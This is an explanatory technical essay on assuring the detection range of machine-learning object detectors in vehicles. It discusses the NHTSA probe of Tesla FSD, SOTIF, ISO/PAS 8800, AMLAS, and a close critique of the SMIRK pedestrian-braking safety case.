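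A warning immediately before a crash is of little use. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react travels 42 m before braking and needs 97 m in total to stop on a dry road. The system therefore has to warn the driver of poor visibility before there is anything to brake for. NHTSA (2026) focused its engineering analysis on whether FSD can detect degradation and alert the driver with enough time to respond. Even an early warning helps only if the driver is attentive. In September 2026, Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reported that NBC News had found dozens of videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas.

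Tesla changed its degradation detection after the fatal crash. According to Jalopnik, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The real number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all of them uniformly. Nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate from these figures, because that also requires the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility.

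Most of what Tesla has told NHTSA is not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. According to an Electrek report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), there are 24 requests, and Tesla faces fines of up to $27,874 a day if it misses the 12 August deadline. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

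Tesla stopped fitting radar to its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021, when Elon Musk said that cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. Jalopnik argues that radar could have detected obstacles that the cameras could not, and says that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. That is right about radar, but fog scatters lidar's laser light, so lidar is a weaker backup in fog. Whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes depends on details that are not public, such as whether the vehicle ahead was moving.

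The engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but it is not a finding that the vehicles are defective. In September 2026, Soha described the recall decision as still to come.

Nobody has established that missing training data caused these crashes. NHTSA defines the problem as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver, which could have several causes. Glare can push the pixels on a car and on the sky behind it to the same maximum value, and more training data would not make that car visible. If the car was still visible in the images, the detector may have had too few training examples of traffic in fog or dust, or the tracker may have dropped a car that the detector had found. Knowing whether the system lost the car or never detected it would help separate these causes, because a system that has tracked a car for some time has evidently recognised it.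 To find the cause, investigators would need the recorded images from each crash. They could then check whether a person can see the vehicle ahead, and whether a detector trained on more footage from poor visibility finds it.

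## Judging the safety argument

NHTSA's investigators are examining crashes that have already happened, but someone who assesses a vehicle before its release has to work from the developer's safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. It starts with a broad claim, such as that the vehicle brakes in time for pedestrians, and divides it into narrower claims until a calculation or test report can support each one.

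For a detector's range, the argument should form a chain of six links.

| Link | What the assessor should find | Usual break |
|---|---|---|
| Required range | A distance in metres for each speed, road surface and class of object, with the assumptions behind it | The requirement gives a recall or an mAP but no distance |
| Data requirements | A minimum number of separate objects in each distance band, up to and beyond the required range | The requirement gives only a total number of images |
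| Coverage evidence | Counts by distance, pixel height and lidar points, made after all software filters have run | The developer counted boxes instead of objects, or counted each condition separately |
| Results by distance | Recall, position error and false detections in each band, with the number of independent objects | The test set stops where the training labels stop |
| Limits on use | A top speed for each condition, calculated from the tested range | The limit for rain allows for longer braking but not for later detection |
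| Monitoring after release | Records of how far away the detector finds objects on the road, and a rule for lowering the speed | The monitor checks only objects that the detector has found |

The assessor should follow one number, such as the required detection distance, through all six links. Suppose a vehicle has to detect objects at 118 m to drive at 130 km/h. The data team asks for labels only out to 100 m because annotators struggle to place boxes beyond that, and the test team stops at 80 m because few labelled objects are farther away. Each team can meet its own requirement, but if the detector first finds a stopped car at 80 m, the vehicle hits it at about 83 km/h.

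### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses a car at 70 m because its training labels stopped at 40 m has not malfunctioned in this sense, because the hardware and code are working as designed. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) cites Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, among others, for the view that conventional safety standards do not fully apply to systems that use machine learning.

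ISO 21448 fills part of this gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the developer's specification or the system's performance. A triggering condition is something in a driving situation that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

In the example, the functional insufficiency is that the detector cannot find cars beyond 40 m. The triggering condition is a stopped car in the lane while the vehicle is going too fast to stop within 40 m, and the hazardous behaviour is late braking. At 30 km/h the vehicle can stop within that distance, so the same insufficiency causes no harm. If the developer never specified a detection distance, the specification is insufficient too, and retraining the detector would not correct that.

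In the SOTIF process, as Borg and colleagues describe it, developers test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. A distance missing from the training data can easily go unnoticed if it is also missing from the test set, but developers can find the gap by counting the labels at each distance.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

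ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to machine learning in vehicles. ISO published the first edition in December 2024. The document is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard and has a maximum life of six years, so an assessor should check which edition a safety case cites.

The specification does not set a minimum number of images or a minimum distance. In the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project has to build its own assurance argument. The draft also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Developers therefore have to get the required range from outside the specification, and if they start with the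 wrong range, they can follow the data clauses carefully and still collect the wrong data.

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties that the specification asks developers to consider for a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness and independence matter most for distances missing from the training data. A complete dataset covers the defined input space, including safety-critical scenarios. A dataset is incomplete if, for example, it has few images of nearby obstacles, or if it has no night scenes and the vehicle drives at night. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test sets.

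The specification also describes a life cycle for datasets, from requirements through design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks that the dataset meets its requirements, while validation checks that it suits its intended use. A dataset with labels out to 80 m can pass verification if the requirement was 80 m, but it should fail validation if the vehicle needs to detect objects at 118 m.

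At several of these stages, developers have to analyse what could be wrong with the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one method, the hazard and operability study, which applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each property of the data. For distance, the developer would consider what happens if the dataset has no labels beyond 75 m, fewer pedestrians at long range than at short range, or wrong distances on some boxes.

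The worked examples show how easily requirements can omit distance. One requires at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, another requires at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data, and a third allows no more than 70% of a labelled pedestrian to be hidden. A dataset in which every car and pedestrian is within 40 m could satisfy all three. The case study includes a check that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but gives no calculation.

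### What AMLAS asks

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case, with argument templates and a process for producing the evidence. The six stages of AMLAS cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment in the vehicle. The method applies to supervised models trained offline (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023), which include most detectors.

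The data stage groups requirements under four headings. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements under these headings for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system.

| Heading | What it covers | Example from SMIRK | What to check for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the data matches the vehicle, its sensors and its operational design domain | Camera position as on the car | Whether recordings from other lenses or camera heights teach a false relation between size and distance |
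| Completeness | Whether the data covers the whole range of conditions | Crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m | Whether distant examples also exist for each class, light level and kind of weather |
| Balance | How the examples are distributed | Representation of both sexes and different ages | Whether the far bands contain enough separate objects |
| Accuracy | Whether measurements and labels are correct | Boxes no more than 10% too large in any dimension | How far an error in box height shifts the distance |

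*Examples from Borg and colleagues.*

Under AMLAS, a developer has to meet the data requirements and also test the model on data that was not used in its development. Borg and colleagues quote its statement that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

SMIRK is a useful example because its developers, a group of Swedish researchers and companies, published the code, the data and the whole safety case. It runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

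The radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If that time is less than 4 s, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the pixels in the bounding box around the pedestrian resemble the training data, and a few simple rules catch impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes all the checks.

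SMIRK has two main machine learning requirements. The system must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under 4 s, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. The second requirement is meant to prevent braking for objects that are not pedestrians.

At 70 km/h, a stationary pedestrian is 78 m away when the time to collision is 4 s, which is within the 80 m limit in most of the performance requirements. A pedestrian running towards the car at 15 km/h, the fastest the domain allows, is 94 m away at the same time to collision, so those requirements do not cover the first part of the approach. This gap does little harm, because on a dry road the car needs to detect that pedestrian at only about 50 m.

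The target of finding 93% of pedestrians has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the number from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in the simulator that it was adequate. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

The team produced the data by placing eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, with crossing pedestrians at every 10 m from 10 to 100 m. They plotted the distances to confirm that the images covered this range. The detector trained on three adults in casual or business clothes. A separate team then tested it on three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

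Many of SMIRK's requirements come from a 2020 safety argument by Gauerhof and colleagues for a system that detects pedestrians at crossings. Borg and colleagues kept its requirements for accurate labels but changed those for completeness, replacing "sufficient" with more specific terms such as "all distances" from 10 to 100 m. An assessor can check whether the data contains pedestrians at 90 m, whereas "sufficient" leaves the developer to decide what is enough. But a single pedestrian at each distance would satisfy the new wording, so requiring a minimum number in each distance band would be better still.

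### SMIRK's results

The team tested the detector on about 209,000 images, first alone and then with the autoencoder as a monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
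| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

*From Borg and colleagues. The first two rows are shares of all images, including some without pedestrians.*

The detector meets the limit on false detections only with the monitor. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system then meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while their results table allows 3%. One of the two numbers may be a misprint, and an assessor would have to find out which is correct.

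Recall by distance shows two further problems.

| Distance | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50–80 m | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Beyond 80 m | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Beyond 80 m, child only | 76.0% | 76.0% |

*Recall, calculated from the results of Borg and colleagues.*

Almost all the misses beyond 80 m were of the child. Borg and colleagues attribute them to the small number of pixels, but the absence of children from the training data may also have contributed. The camera has a focal length of about 900 pixels, so an adult 1.7 m tall is 15 pixels high at 100 m, the farthest starting distance in the data. A child 1.2 m tall is that small at 71 m, so beyond that distance the child was smaller in the image than the pedestrians the training data covered. Retraining the detector with a child in the data would show how much this mattered. The team treats distances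 beyond 80 m as outside the operational design domain, which is reasonable given the required range of about 50 m.

### How SMIRK's monitor causes missed pedestrians

The drop in recall under 50 m is more serious, because the car may already need to brake at that distance. The monitor raised the number of misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker.

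If the three figures appear equally often within 50 m, SMIRK missed the construction worker in at least 8% of his images there, above the limit of 7%. The average of 3.2% does not show this. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, but not for the construction worker. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the monitor was probably rejecting him as unfamiliar input, as it is required to do. But road workers are among the people a car is most likely to encounter standing on a rural road.

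When the monitor rejects a pedestrian, the car does not brake, and it treats that pedestrian as rejected in every later frame. Below 45 km/h, a stationary pedestrian is less than 50 m away when the time to collision reaches 4 s. If the monitor rejects the pedestrian in the first frame, the car never brakes for that person.

Borg and colleagues chose this response because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about sudden unwanted braking. This argument is fair for a driver-assistance system with an attentive driver, but it would not work for a driverless vehicle, where rejecting the input has to make the vehicle more cautious.

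Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away. The team repeated the scenarios with small random changes and again found no failures. Eight of these 50 tests used the construction worker. If the system failed to brake for him 8% of the time, there would still be about a 50% chance that all eight tests succeeded.

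The monitor was also unreliable at very short range, which the team attributes to a lack of close-up images in the training data. They switched the monitor off for objects within 10 m. For pedestrians partly outside the image, recall was 84% without the monitor and 78% with it.

### What SMIRK's safety case can support

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its operational design domain. They also say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety argument would carry over to one, but they expect the work on data and deployment would change the most.

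The simulated scenes contain almost nothing that could be mistaken for a pedestrian unless the team put it there, so the rate of false detections would probably be higher on a real road. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature. The 202,712 test images with pedestrians show only three of the simulator's eight pedestrian figures. That is a large share of the figures, but a test in which a detector found three randomly chosen real people without a miss would show only that its recall was at least about 37%, at 95% confidence.

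The safety case is still a good model in several respects. It gives distances in metres, reports results by distance and keeps the test figures separate from the training figures. Because the team published the counts, an outsider can find the problem with the construction worker, which an average alone would have hidden.

### Whether tests can carry the argument

Safety engineers disagree about whether coverage and test results can justify relying on a learned detector, or whether safety must depend mainly on independent sensors and monitoring on the road.

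The case for testing the detector is that the vehicle depends on it to recognise road users. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the model's performance and robustness. Distance suits this approach well because it is a single quantity that testers can divide into bands. Backups also need their own test evidence, as SMIRK's monitor shows. Radar and lidar have trouble with some of the most important objects, such as stopped cars and low obstacles.

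Sahu and Carlan argue against relying on tests alone, because no practical test set can cover every real situation and results on a test set are hard to extrapolate to the whole operational design domain. However much data the developer adds, many inputs remain untested, and the system's behavior on them is not guaranteed. They therefore want monitors to restrict the model's output when the vehicle meets such inputs. Borg and colleagues cite a related argument by Willers and colleagues that accuracy scores cannot establish safety.

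A tester needs to run a detector on about 300,000 independent objects without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one object in 100,000.

Testing a second sensor separately does little to reduce the number of objects needed to prove a low combined miss rate. If the camera misses one object in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100 of those, both miss only one in 100,000. To prove the radar's figure, the tester needs 299 objects that the camera missed and the radar found. At one camera miss per 1,000 objects, collecting them takes about 299,000 objects, almost exactly as many as testing the two sensors together.

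A second sensor therefore reduces the amount of testing only if the developer has a good physical reason to expect the camera and radar to fail separately, or can make the camera miss cars on purpose. The second option is practical because the developer can place cars beyond the detector's range, where it misses most of them, and record whether the radar finds them. This test would not show that the radar also finds cars the camera misses for other reasons, such as a car half hidden behind a lorry.

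The two positions are closer in practice, since Sahu and Carlan combine test data with monitors in their example. They call a test set good if it uncovers failures, so they expect scores to fall as the test set improves. An assessor needs to know whether a developer built a test set to find failures or to estimate how often they happen, because a recall of 80% means something different in each case. Sahu and Carlan also suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor but still cause a failure. For missed objects, this works only if the developer has another way to know the object was there.

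The argument for independent protection is stronger at an untested distance, because there are no test results to rely on. But the second sensor must be able to slow the vehicle by itself. In SMIRK, the camera detector runs after the radar has detected an object on a collision course, and the car does not brake if the detector fails to recognise a pedestrian. The radar therefore helps prevent unnecessary braking but does not protect against a missed pedestrian. If no independent sensor works well enough, the developer can still limit the vehicle's speed to suit the distance covered by the tests.

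### Questions for the developer

An assessor can look for an untested range by asking the developer:

1. At top speed, how far away must the vehicle detect a stopped car, a pedestrian and an oncoming car, on dry and on wet roads?
2. How many different pedestrians does the training data contain in the last 20 m before that distance, by day and by night?
3. Where do the training labels stop, and does training treat visible objects beyond that point as background?
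4. How many different objects of each class did the test include at the required range, and how far away was the farthest?
5. What is the recall in each distance band for each class, with the monitor switched on?
6. In which conditions has nobody measured the detection range, and what prevents the vehicle from driving in them?
7. If the detector outputs no box for a stopped car at the required range, what else will slow the vehicle down?
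8. Which of these tests did the developer repeat after the last change to the model, the camera or the image size?
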